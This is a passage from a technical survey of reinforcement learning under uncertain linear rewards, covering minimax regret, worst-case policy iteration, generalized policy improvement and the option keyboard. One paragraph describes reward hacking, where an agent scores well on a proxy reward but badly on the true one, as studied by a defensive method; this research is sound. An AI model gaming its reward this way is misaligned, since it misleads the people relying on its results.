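The agent can beat the expert if it knows which features are good. A mixture of 7/12 B and 5/12 C has ψ = (4.67, 7.67), so it earns 0.67 more than D under every weight vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give an algorithm that may do substantially better than the expert. It treats the task as a repeated game and finds the agent's strategy with the multiplicative-weights method, which repeatedly adjusts the weight on each option according to its past performance.

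Their algorithm also works without an expert. ψ_E then drops out, and the problem is to find a single policy, scored by its value. Zahavy and colleagues observe that, for weights in the unit ball, apprenticeship learning without an expert amounts to finding the policy with the shortest ψ. They describe their own problem as a modified version of apprenticeship learning in which the agent has no expert, sees the reward before it acts, and prepares a set of policies instead of one.

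### Minimax regret under uncertain rewards

In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) study regret, the gap in performance between the best strategy chosen after the reward is known and a strategy chosen before. They prove that finding the single policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

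In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier also gave a linear program that finds the minimax-regret policy from a list of all policies that are optimal for some possible reward. They call these policies nondominated. (D is dominated, because no linear reward makes it optimal.) The list helps because regret compares the agent's policy with the optimal policy for the adversary's reward, and that optimal policy is always on the list. For each policy on the list, a small linear program finds the reward under which that policy beats the agent's by the most. In tests on very small random environments, this method took about a tenth as long as an earlier one that didn't use the list.

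A coverage set is useful even to an agent that will run only one policy, but finding it can take far longer than using it. With 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of two nondominated policies when the reward had two dimensions, 760 when it had six and 6,116 when it had eight. Finding them took about a second with two dimensions and 22 hours with eight.

A partial list can be enough. Regan and Boutilier prove that if the list is an ε-coverage set, the resulting policy's highest regret is within 2ε of the minimum, and in fact it is within ε. The partial list understates the optimal value by at most ε, so the policy's true highest regret is at most ε above the regret computed from the list. That computed regret can't exceed the true minimum, because a shorter list only restricts the adversary. In environments with 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies brought the relative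 error in the computed regret below 2%. In their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they add and remove policies as the agent learns more about the reward, because the full list is generally too long.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) addresses the remaining problem, in which the set is scored by regret and its size is fixed. The agent prepares k policies for a range of possible environments, learns which environment it is in, and picks one of the policies. The paper proves that minimizing the highest regret is NP-hard here too, and gives the first exact algorithm. Optimistic linear support instead fixes the tolerance and lets the number of policies grow.

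### Value or regret?

In the table at the start of this section, the best committed policy for value was also the best for regret. That happened because the optimum was 10 at both ends of W. Suppose instead that w₁ is known to lie between 0.5 and 1. The optimum is now 7 at one end and 10 at the other, and the two criteria disagree:

| Policy | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 2 |
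| Half A, half B | 6 | 1 |

B has the best worst-case value because it is optimal under equal weights, where no policy earns more than 7. The mixture earns 1 less than B under those weights, but it avoids B's loss of 2 when only the first feature matters.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for using regret instead of worst-case value. Planning for the worst-case value produces conservative policies, because the plan may be chosen for a reward under which every policy does badly. A policy has regret under a reward only if another policy would have earned more under that reward.

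Another argument for regret is that the policy with the best worst-case value can depend on where each feature's scale starts. If we subtract 5 from every feature total in the example, all policies' values change by the same amount for any given w, so their ranking and regrets stay the same. But the coin flip between A and C moves from (5, 5) to (0, 0), and with weights in the unit ball it replaces E as the policy with the best worst-case value.

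Both criteria require putting different rewards on a common scale. Doubling a weight vector doubles both the value and the regret under it, so stretching W in one direction makes the adversary more likely to choose rewards in that direction.

Regan and Boutilier also compared the criteria in experiments where the agent could ask a user whether the reward for some action in some state was at least a given number. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, an agent guided by regret found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. After the earliest questions, it also had a higher worst-case value than agents that were maximizing that value. The advantage came from asking more useful questions, since with the same information no policy can have a higher worst-case value than the one that maximizes it. In a second test, on sharing computing resources between servers,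 the regret-guided agent asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for an agent guided by worst-case value.

Worst-case value is the better criterion when the adversary is real, as with the hidden sensors, or when the agent must meet an absolute standard. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a contest between welding robots with three judges, one each for speed, power use and precision. Each judge can eliminate a robot, so the designer should maximize the lowest of the three scores. A robot that scores poorly with one judge can be eliminated even if no other robot could have scored much better.

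Worst-case value is also easier to verify than regret. To compute it for a stored set, the agent needs only the policies' successor features and a small convex program. To compute regret, the agent also needs the optimal value under every w, and optimistic linear support can require millions of solver calls to find it. If the agent learns its policies by trial and error, it may not know the optimal value under any w.

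## How are policies discovered against the worst-case reward?

Zahavy and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a set of policies one at a time, training each for the reward under which the existing set does worst. If training finds an optimal policy each time, the algorithm reaches the best possible worst-case value and then stops, even if the set still has high regret under other rewards.

### The algorithm

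1. Draw random weights and train a policy for them.
2. Find the weights in W under which the best stored policy earns the least.
3. Train a policy for those weights.
4. If the new policy earns more under those weights than the stored ones do, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Alegre and colleagues call this worst-case policy iteration. Step 2 finds the w in W that minimizes the largest of w·ψ₁, …, w·ψₙ. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so a standard solver finds the minimum quickly. The solver needs only the successor features of the stored policies, so almost all the computation goes into training.

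The table traces two runs of the five-action example. Both start with B, but they use different sets of weights.

| W | Stored set | Worst weights | Set's value | Best policy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, sum to one | {B} | (0, 1) | 6 | C, worth 10 |
| Non-negative, sum to one | {B, C} | (1/3, 2/3) | 6.67 | B or C, worth 6.67 |
| Unit ball | {B} | (−0.8, −0.6) | −10 | E, worth −4.2 |
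| Unit ball | {B, E} | (−0.71, −0.71) | −4.24 | E, worth −4.24 |

The first run stops at {B, C} without finding A, so the set has a regret of 2 under (1, 0). The second stops at {B, E} and misses both A and C. That set's largest regret is 7.55, at weights of about (−0.51, 0.86), where C would earn 8.57 and the stored policies earn 1.03.

The outcome depends on the first policy. With non-negative weights, a run that starts with A adds C and then B, which completes the coverage set. With the unit ball, no starting policy leads to all four vertices:

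| First policy | Chance | Final set | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 75% | {A, C, E} | −4.24 | 2.83 |
| B | 13% | {B, E} | −4.24 | 7.55 |
| E | 12% | {E} | −4.24 | 7.62 |

The first weights point in a uniformly random direction, so each chance is the angle of the corresponding cone computed earlier, divided by 360°. All the runs reach the same worst-case value, but their largest regrets differ by a factor of almost three.

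### Why every added policy raises the worst-case value

Adding a policy can never lower the worst-case value. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, in their algorithm, each addition strictly raises it. The proof depends on each set having only one worst weight vector.

Adding a new policy raises the worst-case value if the old set has only one worst case. Suppose instead that the value stayed at v. Let w be the worst weights for the old set and w′ the worst weights for the enlarged one. The enlarged set earns v under w′, so the old set earns at most v there, which makes w′ a worst case for the old set too. Since the old set has only one worst case, w′ = w. But the algorithm added the new policy because it earns more than v under w, so the enlarged set also earns more than v there, which is a contradiction.

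For weights in the unit ball, the worst-case reward is unique whenever its value v is negative. Suppose two different weight vectors both gave v. At their midpoint, every stored policy would earn at most v. The midpoint has length less than 1, so scaling it up to length 1 would push every policy's value below v, which contradicts v being the worst-case value.

The proof needs non-negative features here. If every stored policy has at least one positive feature total and no negative ones, then setting all the weights to the same negative number gives every policy a negative value, so v is negative. The paper's main text mentions only that the features must be bounded, but its appendix relies on them being non-negative.

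With signed features, the theorem can fail, but only once the set has reached the best possible worst-case value. Suppose the stored policies have successor features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The set earns |w₁|, so its worst-case value is 0, and every w with w₁ = 0 is a worst case. If the solver returns w = (0, 1), a policy with features (0, 1) earns 1 there, and the algorithm adds it. This reduces regret but leaves the worst-case value at 0, which no set can exceed because the unit ball includes w = 0.

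The shape of W also matters. If the example had a sixth action with features (7, 7), it would earn 7 under all non-negative weights that sum to one, so all of them would be worst cases. The solver could return (1, 0), and the algorithm would add A without raising the worst-case value. Zahavy and colleagues note that if each weight can instead be anything between −1 and 1 and the features are non-negative, the worst case always sets every weight to −1. The algorithm would then train for that reward once and stop with at most two policies.

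### What the stopping rule proves

Zahavy and colleagues show that when the algorithm stops, adding one more policy can't raise the worst-case value. In fact, no set of any size could do better, because the stored set achieves the optimal value v*(w) at the final weights w, and no other set can exceed v*(w) there.

The same argument gives an error bound in every round. No set can guarantee more than the newly trained policy's value under the current worst weights. In the second run above, this limit was −4.2 in the first round. The final value was −4.24, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.05 could have added E and skipped the last training run.

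The ceiling of −1/√d described earlier applies whenever exactly one feature equals 1 at each step and the rest are 0. A set reaches this ceiling if, for example, it contains d policies that each keep a different feature at 1 at every step.

The stopping rule assumes that training finds an optimal policy. If training finds a suboptimal policy in some round, that policy may seem to gain nothing, and the algorithm will stop too early.

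### Removing inactive policies

An agent with little memory can also delete policies as it goes. Zahavy and colleagues call a stored policy active if it ties for the highest value under the current worst weights. They prove that deleting the inactive policies doesn't change the set's worst-case value, and that adding the next policy still raises it. Only active policies determine the set's value very close to the worst weights, so those weights are still a local minimum after the deletion. Because the set's value is a convex function of the weights, this local minimum is also a global one.

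But deleting inactive policies can greatly increase regret. The run with non-negative weights that started from A ended with {A, B, C}. The worst weights for this set are (1/3, 2/3), where B and C tie at 6.67 and A earns 3.33. Deleting A raises the largest regret from 0 to 2. In the unit-ball run that ended with {A, C, E}, only E is active, and deleting A and C raises the largest regret from 2.83 to 7.62.

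More than one policy usually remains active when training returns deterministic policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with one decision between two actions, where an agent that picks the first action with probability x has a worst-case return proportional to the smaller of x and 1 − x. The best single policy therefore picks each action with probability 1/2. Worst-case policy iteration would instead store the two actions as separate policies, because each training task has a fixed reward and therefore a deterministic optimal policy.

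### Each round is a Frank-Wolfe step

The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimizes a smooth convex function over a polytope. At each step, it finds the vertex that minimizes the function's linear approximation at the current point, then moves part of the way towards that vertex. This suits reinforcement learning because finding the best vertex for a linear function means finding the best policy for a fixed reward, so the agent never has to list the polytope's vertices. The "fully corrective" version moves to the best mixture of all the vertices found so far, instead of moving along a line towards the newest one.

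In a later paper on diverse policies, Zahavy and colleagues prove that worst-case policy iteration over the unit ball is the fully corrective Frank-Wolfe method applied to ½‖ψ‖², half the squared length of ψ. The proof uses the shortest vector q in the hull of the stored policies. As shown earlier, the worst weights point directly away from q, so w = −q/‖q‖. The gradient of ½‖ψ‖² at q is q, so Frank-Wolfe picks the vertex with the lowest q·ψ, which is the policy with the highest value under w. Both methods add this policy, find the shortest vector in the enlarged hull, and repeat.

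The search starts with A, so the shortest vector is initially (10, 0). Adding C moves it to (5, 5), and adding E moves it to (3, 3), where it stays. Its length falls from 10 to 7.07 to 4.24, matching the rise in the worst-case value. The search doesn't need B because B doesn't bring the vector closer to the origin.

Known results about Frank-Wolfe then show how fast the algorithm converges. In each round, the gap between ½‖q‖² and its minimum shrinks at least by the factor

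1 − δ²/(4M²),

where M is the largest distance between two points of the polytope, and δ is its "pyramidal width", which is small when the polytope has thin or sharp parts. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best worst-case value therefore grows only as log(1/ε). This fast rate can't carry over to regret. In Yang's chain of 20 collect-or-decline stages, where zero regret takes over a million policies, a run that starts by collecting everything adds the policy that declines everything and stops.

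### The link to apprenticeship learning

An appendix to the original paper compares the algorithm with apprenticeship learning when there is no expert. It states that there is "no direct connection" between the policies the two methods discover, because the methods train for different rewards. The later result on Frank-Wolfe contradicts this, at least when the expert's successor features ψ_E are set to zero.

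The first algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper finds a weight vector w of length at most 1 that maximizes the smallest value of w·(ψ_E − ψᵢ) over the policies found so far, then trains a policy for it. When ψ_E = 0, this minimizes the largest w·ψᵢ, which is step 2 of worst-case policy iteration. The two methods therefore train for the same rewards if they start from the same policy.

Their second algorithm keeps a mixture of past policies and trains each new policy with reward weights equal to ψ_E minus the mixture's successor features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* shows that this is the Frank-Wolfe method applied to the squared distance from ψ_E. With ψ_E = 0, it also moves towards the shortest vector in the feature polytope. If it and worst-case policy iteration start from the same policy and break ties alike, they train the same first three policies, because the hull of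 two policies is the line segment between them. The algorithms can differ from the fourth policy on.

Ordinary Frank-Wolfe can be much slower, because a poor early policy's share of the mixture shrinks only gradually. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* adds "away steps", which directly reduce the share of such policies and restore the log(1/ε) rate. The fully corrective method can drop poor policies at once.

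### Experiments in a grid and with simulated bodies

Zahavy and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a 10 × 10 grid with four classes of items. There were five features, one for each class and one for squares with no item. In each round, the agent trained a policy for 500,000 steps, then estimated its successor features over another 500,000. The worst-case value reached the ceiling of −1/√5, or −0.447, after three rounds.

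The algorithm is designed to raise the worst-case value, and in an experiment with ten features it achieved a higher one than two simpler ways of choosing training tasks. One of these rewarded a single different feature in each round, and the other drew random weights.

The experiments also measured average performance over 500 rewards drawn at random from the unit ball, repeated with ten random seeds. The algorithm needed two policies to reach an average value of 0.07, while the baselines needed four. It needed four policies to reach 0.1, while the baselines needed seven and nine. The paper calls this "a bit surprising", because nothing in the algorithm aims for a high average. The result suggests that worst-case tasks are a good choice for an agent that can train only a few policies. It doesn't show that the set comes close to covering all rewards, because regret can be large under some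 rewards even when the average is high.

The second set of experiments used six simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker) from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of movement tasks. The agent ignored the suite's own rewards. Its features were the body's observed positions and velocities, ranging from three features for Pendulum to 24 for Walker, and it trained each policy for two million steps. The worst-case value rose as the set of policies grew, even though the proof assumes non-negative features and velocities can be negative.

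### Does robustness lead to diversity?

The discovered policies behaved differently from one another. In the grid, one avoided all items while another sought out two particular classes. Cheetah, Hopper and Walker learned various ways of moving, as well as postures the paper calls "yoga poses". The paper argues that this variety comes from how the adversary chooses rewards. To make the whole set perform poorly, the adversary has to compromise between penalizing the features that different policies rely on, so the reward it chooses changes as the set changes. The paper compares the resulting set to a diversified stock portfolio, which is less exposed to any one risk.

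The argument explains why the first few policies tend to differ, but not why the algorithm should keep finding new ones. Once the hull contains the shortest vector in the polytope, the worst weights stop changing, and the algorithm does not discover the remaining behaviors.

To get more variety, Zahavy and colleagues tried requiring the weights to average zero. They report that more policies then affected the worst-case value and that each policy focused on fewer items. Their evidence for the first claim is that the value converged in two rounds instead of three, which seems to suggest the opposite.

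In theory, the constraint shouldn't change which policies the algorithm finds in this grid until it reaches the ceiling. Exactly one feature is active at each step, so subtracting the average weight from every weight changes all policies' values equally. Let u be the vector whose d entries are all 1/d. The constrained adversary looks for the point of the hull nearest to u, instead of the one nearest to the origin. But scaled successor features sum to one, so

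‖ψ − u‖² = ‖ψ‖² − 1/d,

and both adversaries find the same point. The rewards they produce differ only by a constant and a positive factor, so they have the same optimal policies. The differences in the experiment may therefore come from chance or imperfect training. Another possible cause is that, at the ceiling, the constrained problem can have several worst cases, and the solver's choice among them can lead to extra policies.

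With other features, the constraint excludes real tasks. In the five-action example, it allows only weights that are multiples of (1, −1), so W no longer contains equal positive weights.

The later paper by Zahavy and colleagues is more critical of worst-case rewards as a source of diversity, because the final set depends on the starting policy and one stochastic policy can be enough. In its experiments, each new policy was trained to differ from earlier ones but had to earn at least 90% of the best known reward on a task, such as making Walker stand. With the worst-case reward as the incentive to differ, the agent found no further variety after three rounds.

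The paper proposes two other rewards. One weights the features by the negative of the stored policies' average successor features. The other is the lowest value of −ψ·φ over the stored policies at each step, where ψ is a stored policy's successor features and φ is the current feature vector. With the second reward, Walker learned eight ways to stand, including on either leg and with its legs spread, and a simulated dog learned to stand on three legs. Diversity was judged by watching videos, and the paper reports no numerical measure.

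Without the 90% requirement and a transformation that keeps the reward bounded, training against the first of these rewards, the average, is ordinary Frank-Wolfe with a fixed schedule of step sizes. It moves towards the same shortest vector as the method it replaces, but more slowly. In the five-action example, starting from A, it finds C and then E at every later step.

### Low value or high regret?

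Worst-case policy iteration looks for the w that minimizes the set's value, while optimistic linear support looks for the w that maximizes its regret.

For {B, C} and non-negative weights, an adversary that minimizes only the set's value chooses (1/3, 2/3), where no policy can improve on the set. It never chooses (1, 0), where the regret is highest, because the set earns 8 there, more than it earns at (1/3, 2/3).

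More generally, the algorithm stops at a reward in W with the lowest optimal value. Alegre and colleagues observed that it learned nothing new after solving this task, and they criticized it for having no guarantee over the whole space of linear rewards.

In return, the search is provably finished after one failed attempt to improve the set, whereas optimistic linear support has to check every corner of the final surface.

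### Adversarial weights in recent methods

Researchers have since applied similar adversaries to language models. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow any weighting of objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, given in the prompt (for example, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). During training, they sample the weights from a probability distribution that shifts towards those under which the model currently scores lowest.

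The adversary controls a distribution over weightings because always training on the worst one would improve the model only for that weighting, and the training target would keep changing abruptly. Limits on the distribution's parameters keep it spread over a range of weightings, so the model keeps training on others too. This avoids the early stopping of worst-case policy iteration.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, no fixed distribution worked well for every pair of objectives. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three fixed ones for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. The adversarial distribution matched or beat all three on both pairs. Training took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for training eleven separate models, one for each weighting tested.

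However, this adversary also selects preferences with low value, although the stated aim is to find those on which the model is under-trained, which are the ones with high regret. When two objectives conflict, even a perfectly trained model may score lower under balanced weights than under extreme ones, and the adversary would still direct training toward the balanced weights.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) also fine-tunes language models against a worst case, but its algorithm computes the worst-case objective separately for each prompt.

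*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restricts the adversary differently. It studies reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward but badly on the true reward. The method optimizes a single policy for the worst linear reward that has a given correlation with the stand-in, measured on the behavior of a trusted reference policy.

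Every candidate reward must also average zero under the reference policy, so w·ψ_ref = 0. A policy's value w·ψ then equals w·(ψ − ψ_ref), which is the apprenticeship-learning objective with the reference policy as the expert. The adversary can't win just by choosing a reward under which every policy does badly, because the reference policy always has value 0.

In simulations of traffic control and pandemic response, this method had the highest worst-case return over linear rewards among the methods tested, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that were missing during training. The adversary's weights also show which features a policy is most vulnerable to.

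*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a regret adversary to choose a set of policies, but the uncertainty is about how the environment behaves, not about the reward. The method divides the possible environments into cells, computes a policy for each cell and tests every policy in every cell. It then groups policies with similar patterns of regret until the set is small enough. With linear rewards, the same approach would compare each policy with the best one for each cell of weights, so it would detect that {B, C} lacks A. But the number of cells needed for a given resolution would grow exponentially with the number of features.

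## Can a smaller set be combined to cover every reward?

The set-max policy chooses one stored policy and runs it from start to finish. An agent can often earn more reward from the same set by choosing a policy again in every state. In some environments, this cuts the number of policies it needs from a million to one. In others, a smaller set only shifts the work to extra training, or to planning after the reward weights are known.

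### Generalized policy improvement

To choose again in every state, the agent needs more than one vector ψ per policy. For each state s and action a it stores ψᵢ(s,a), the expected discounted features from taking a in s and following policy i afterwards. When it receives w, the value of that plan is w·ψᵢ(s,a). Generalized policy improvement (GPI) takes the action a with the largest

maxᵢ w·ψᵢ(s,a),

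where the maximum runs over the stored policies. In the next state the agent compares all the policies again, and it may rely on a different one.

In the two-state environment from earlier, a GPI agent can earn more than any of its stored policies. Three policies covered every reward for an agent that started in state 0. But when the reward was 1 for each stay in state 0, all three earned 0 from state 1, where the optimum was 9. One of the three stays in whichever state it is in, so switching to state 0 and then following that policy earns 9. Staying in state 1 for the first step and then following any of the three earns 0. A GPI agent therefore switches and then stays in state 0, which earns the optimal 9.

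Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. Let M(s,a) be the highest of the values w·ψᵢ(s,a), which is what the agent earns if it takes a and then commits to the best stored policy for that action. Suppose it delays this commitment by one step and lets GPI choose the action in the next state s'. From s' on, this plan is worth the largest M(s',b) over all actions b. One of those actions is the one policy i would take, so the plan is worth at least as much as following policy i from s'. This holds for every i, so the delay never brings the value below M(s,a). Further delays can't lower the value either. An agent that delays forever is following GPI, and discounting shrinks the effect of the postponed commitment to zero.

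The set-max policy commits to one policy at the start, so GPI is never worse. Alegre and colleagues noted in 2022 that GPI over a coverage set is therefore optimal for every w in W. GPI over a smaller set may or may not be optimal for every w.

GPI needs more memory and computation than the set-max policy. With n stored policies and |A| actions, the set-max policy computes n dot products in total, while GPI computes n × |A| at every step. GPI also needs successor features for actions that the stored policies never take, and these can account for most of its ability to cover rewards. In the five-action example, each action ends the episode, so ψ(s,a) is just the action's feature vector. GPI with only policy A stored therefore picks B under equal weights and E when both weights are negative. One policy is enough to cover every reward here because its successor features include the outcomes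 of all five actions.

### A million policies replaced by one

In Yang's chain, an agent collects or declines one unit of a new feature at each of 20 stages, and a coverage set for signed weights needs 2²⁰ policies. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) can act optimally for every w with only one stored policy, the one that always declines. At stage i, collecting and then following that policy has value wᵢ (times the discount), while declining has value 0, so GPI collects exactly when wᵢ is positive.

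This works because the agent's choice at one stage does not affect the later stages. The stored policy's later behavior therefore adds the same amount to the value of each action, so two actions differ in value only by their immediate rewards. Any single policy would work as the stored one, however bad it is. The same holds for the chains in which many stages share a few features.

The agent stores 40 vectors, one for each action at each stage, instead of a million policies, and it needs no training after it receives w. But the environment was already easy, since an agent that planned from scratch would examine the same 40 actions and check the same 20 signs. The coverage set was large because it listed every combination of choices that the agent can make separately.

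### When choices interact

Suppose instead that the agent can buy a key at the first stage, which adds 1 to feature 1. With the key, it can open a chest at the second stage, which adds 1 to feature 2. Without discounting, the possible totals are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These form a triangle, so a coverage set for all directions has three policies.

Suppose the only stored policy never buys the key and never opens the chest, and let w = (−1, 3), so the key costs 1 and the chest is worth 3. Buying the key and then following the stored policy is worth −1 because the chest stays shut, while skipping the key is worth 0. GPI therefore skips the key and earns 0, although buying it and opening the chest would earn 2.

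Adding the policy that buys and opens solves the problem. GPI now assigns the key a value equal to the larger of w₁ and w₁ + w₂, which is the key's value when the agent makes the best choice at the chest. These two policies are therefore enough for every w, whereas a coverage set needs three.

However, GPI's result depends on what the first policy would do in a state it never reaches. Suppose we replace that policy with one that never buys a key but would open the chest if it had one. Its totals from the start are still (0, 0), so it occupies the same vertex. Under w = (1, −3), where the key is valuable and opening the chest does harm, both stored policies would open the chest after a purchase. GPI therefore assigns buying a value of −2, skips the key and earns 0, although buying it and leaving the chest shut would earn 1. Two policies with the same ψ are interchangeable for the set-max policy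 but not for GPI, so we can't tell from the feature polytope alone which small sets work for GPI.

### One policy per feature

In a larger environment, a policy that avoids everything gives GPI little useful information. It never approaches a distant item, so its successor features don't indicate which direction leads to one. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, instead store one policy for each feature. Policy i collects feature i and avoids all the others. The agent can learn it from a reward with a positive weight on feature i and negative weights on the rest. According to their theorem, GPI over these d policies earns the highest possible total reward for every w. If the agent can collect or avoid each feature separately, the possible feature totals include the 2^d corners of a box, so d policies would replace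 2^d.

The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and independent features. Each feature is either 0 or a fixed positive number, and none is active on the first step. For each feature, every start must also have a route that triggers that feature wherever it occurs and never triggers another. The agent's score is its total undiscounted reward, although GPI still uses discounted successor features. Alver and Precup chose this score because it ignores how long the agent takes. A finite coverage set is enough to guarantee discounted optimality, though it can be very large; they thought the guarantee would require policies for infinitely many weight vectors.

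The proof starts from the fact that policy i collects only feature i, so its value under w depends only on wᵢ. An agent using GPI heads for the positively weighted feature with the highest discounted value, then for the next. The proof's conclusion is that the agent collects every feature with a positive weight and none with a negative one, but this doesn't follow from the assumptions.

Suppose the agent's first move is a one-way fork. The left path leads to an item of type 1. The right path passes an item of type 2 and then one of type 3, and the agent can avoid either. All the assumptions hold. With weights (1, 0.8, 0.8), the best single-feature policy is worth 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, before discounting. GPI goes left and earns 1, although collecting both items on the right would earn 1.6. No stored policy collects both items, so none of the values GPI compares at the fork includes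 both rewards.

Discounting causes a smaller error. Suppose a wanted item of weight 1 lies directly behind an unwanted one of weight −0.05, and γ = 0.95. Walking straight through is worth −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90, while a detour that reaches the wanted item on the fourth move is worth 0.95³ = 0.86. GPI therefore walks through and gets an undiscounted total of 0.95 instead of 1. The proof does not account for this because it sets the successor features of unwanted items to zero even for an action that picks one up.

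The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, that collecting one item never puts another out of reach. A discount factor close to 1 keeps the second error small. The grid in which Alver and Precup tested the method is open, and the agent has 50 moves to pick up or avoid items of two types, so neither problem should hurt its performance much. Two independent policies, each trained to collect one type and avoid the other, did well on all 17 test tasks, which covered every direction except those where both types are bad. Adding three more policies didn't help. Two policies that each collected one type and were indifferent to the other failed when the agent had to avoid a type. The independent policies also stayed ahead when the agent's moves sometimes slipped, with probability 0.125 or 0.25, although the theorem doesn't cover random transitions.

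In the same grid, worst-case policy iteration ended with one of a dozen sets, depending on its first reward. Only some of these sets contained both independent policies, and the method's average results were worse.

If the extra assumption holds, the agent trains only d policies, and a new w requires only dot products. But someone has to supply features that the agent can control separately. For example, a robot that burns fuel whenever it moves can't collect anything without triggering the fuel feature.

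### The option keyboard

GPI went wrong at the fork because it used the true weights. If the agent had used the weights (0, 1, 1) for that one move, it would have turned right. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method. A learned meta-policy chooses weights z based on the current state, and GPI uses z in place of the true weights w. The agent takes the action a with the largest maxᵢ z·ψᵢ(s,a), but its performance is still measured by the real reward w·φ. If z always equals w, the method reduces to plain GPI.

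The name comes from a comparison with a piano. A z with a single positive entry is a key, which runs one basic skill, and other vectors are chords. Barreto and colleagues argue for combining skills by adding their rewards instead of averaging their actions. Averaging two ways of grasping an object may produce a motion that fails to grasp it, whereas adding rewards preserves each skill's goal. A chord can also produce an action that none of the stored policies would take in that state, so switching between policies can't reproduce it. In the original version, the agent keeps each chord until GPI selects a special action that ends it, and then the meta-policy picks another.

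The keyboard can need fewer base policies than GPI, but the number it needs is a poor measure of the work involved. In the key and chest example, GPI failed when the only stored policy was the one that never buys the key and never opens the chest. The keyboard succeeds with that same policy, because z = (1, 0) makes the agent buy the key and z = (0, 1) then makes it open the chest. But the stored successor features don't connect the key to the chest, so the meta-policy has to learn that connection from rewards, just as an agent with no stored policies would.

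More generally, if some z selects each action in each state, the keyboard can express every deterministic policy with one base policy. Choosing z is then just an indirect way of choosing the action. The method saves training when good choices of z are simpler than good choices of actions, for example when the same z stays right for many steps.

### A basis that provably suffices

The original keyboard left open which base policies to store. The Option Keyboard Basis (OKB), which Alegre and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, builds the set automatically. Its meta-policy receives w as well as the state, so it can handle a new linear task without further training. The algorithm has an inner loop that trains the meta-policy and an outer loop that adds base policies:

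1. Train one base policy, for example for equal weights.
2. Find the corner weights of the policies that the keyboard currently produces, and train the meta-policy on these and all earlier corner weights. Repeat until no new corner weights appear.
3. Check the corner weights of both the base set and the keyboard's policies. List those for which the keyboard can't express an optimal policy.
4. If the list is empty, stop. Otherwise train a base policy for one weight on the list, delete any redundant base policies and return to step 2.

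The inner loop is optimistic linear support with a keyboard as the solver. The check in step 3 uses the advantage of an action, which is how much the agent gains by taking that action once and then returning to the meta-policy:

reward + γ × (value from the next state) − (value from the current state)

Suppose the meta-policy has finished training on w and some action still has a positive advantage. The keyboard can't produce that action with any z, because otherwise the meta-policy could switch to that z and get more reward, and training wouldn't be finished. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, the policy satisfies Bellman's condition for optimality, and w needs no new base policy.

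In practice, the agent computes advantages from learned value estimates on a sample of past experience, then adds a policy for the weights with the highest average positive advantage. The agent can't distinguish an action the meta-policy hasn't yet learned to produce from one it can't express, so it may add policies that more training would have made unnecessary.

Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every w in W and stores no more base policies than the smallest coverage set. They note that the two numbers are equal when no task's optimal policy can be built from policies for other tasks, as when each task requires its own corridor. They don't prove that the basis is the smallest that would work, and "optimal" in the paper's title refers only to the value that the keyboard obtains.

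The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal base policy, and an optimal meta-policy whenever the keyboard can express one. It also requires the meta-policy to solve every corner weight of the final surface. The agent therefore doesn't have to store the large coverage set, but training still has to compute it. In the chain with ten stages and 20 features, non-negative weights make 1,024 different vectors optimal. GPI is already optimal there with a single base policy, but the inner loop can finish only after it has trained the meta-policy on at least 1,024 weight vectors, because it computes one policy vector for each. With many features, the surface may have far more corners than policies.

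One network learns all these tasks together, so training it needn't take 1,024 times as long as training on one task. The theorem doesn't cover how well the network generalizes between weights, which is an empirical question. In the experiments, Alegre and colleagues stopped the inner loop after five rounds, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the keyboards they tested.

### Minecart, Highway and a robot arm

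The experiments count the interactions OKB uses to train its meta-policy. Every method received the same number of interactions with the environment for each base policy it added: 25,000 in Minecart, 50,000 in FetchPickAndPlace and 100,000 in Highway. SFOLS, the version of optimistic linear support that uses successor features and GPI, could use all of them to train base policies, while OKB used half for the meta-policy. The score was the average return over a spread of test weights, in 15 runs.

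Minecart's three features track two kinds of ore and the fuel the cart uses. OKB came close to the best possible performance there with two or three base policies. Highway's three features reward speed and driving in the right-hand lane and penalize lane changes. OKB beat SFOLS in both environments. A variant of OKB that chose its training weights at random did well in Minecart but worse in Highway, so the choice of new base policies mattered in Highway.

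In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm moves a block on a table. Each feature is the negative distance from the block to one target, and the tests used two, four, six and eight targets. As the number of targets increased, OKB's lead over SFOLS grew, but its lead over the random variant shrank. Alegre and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to the keyboard's ability to express a wider range of behaviors when there are more features.

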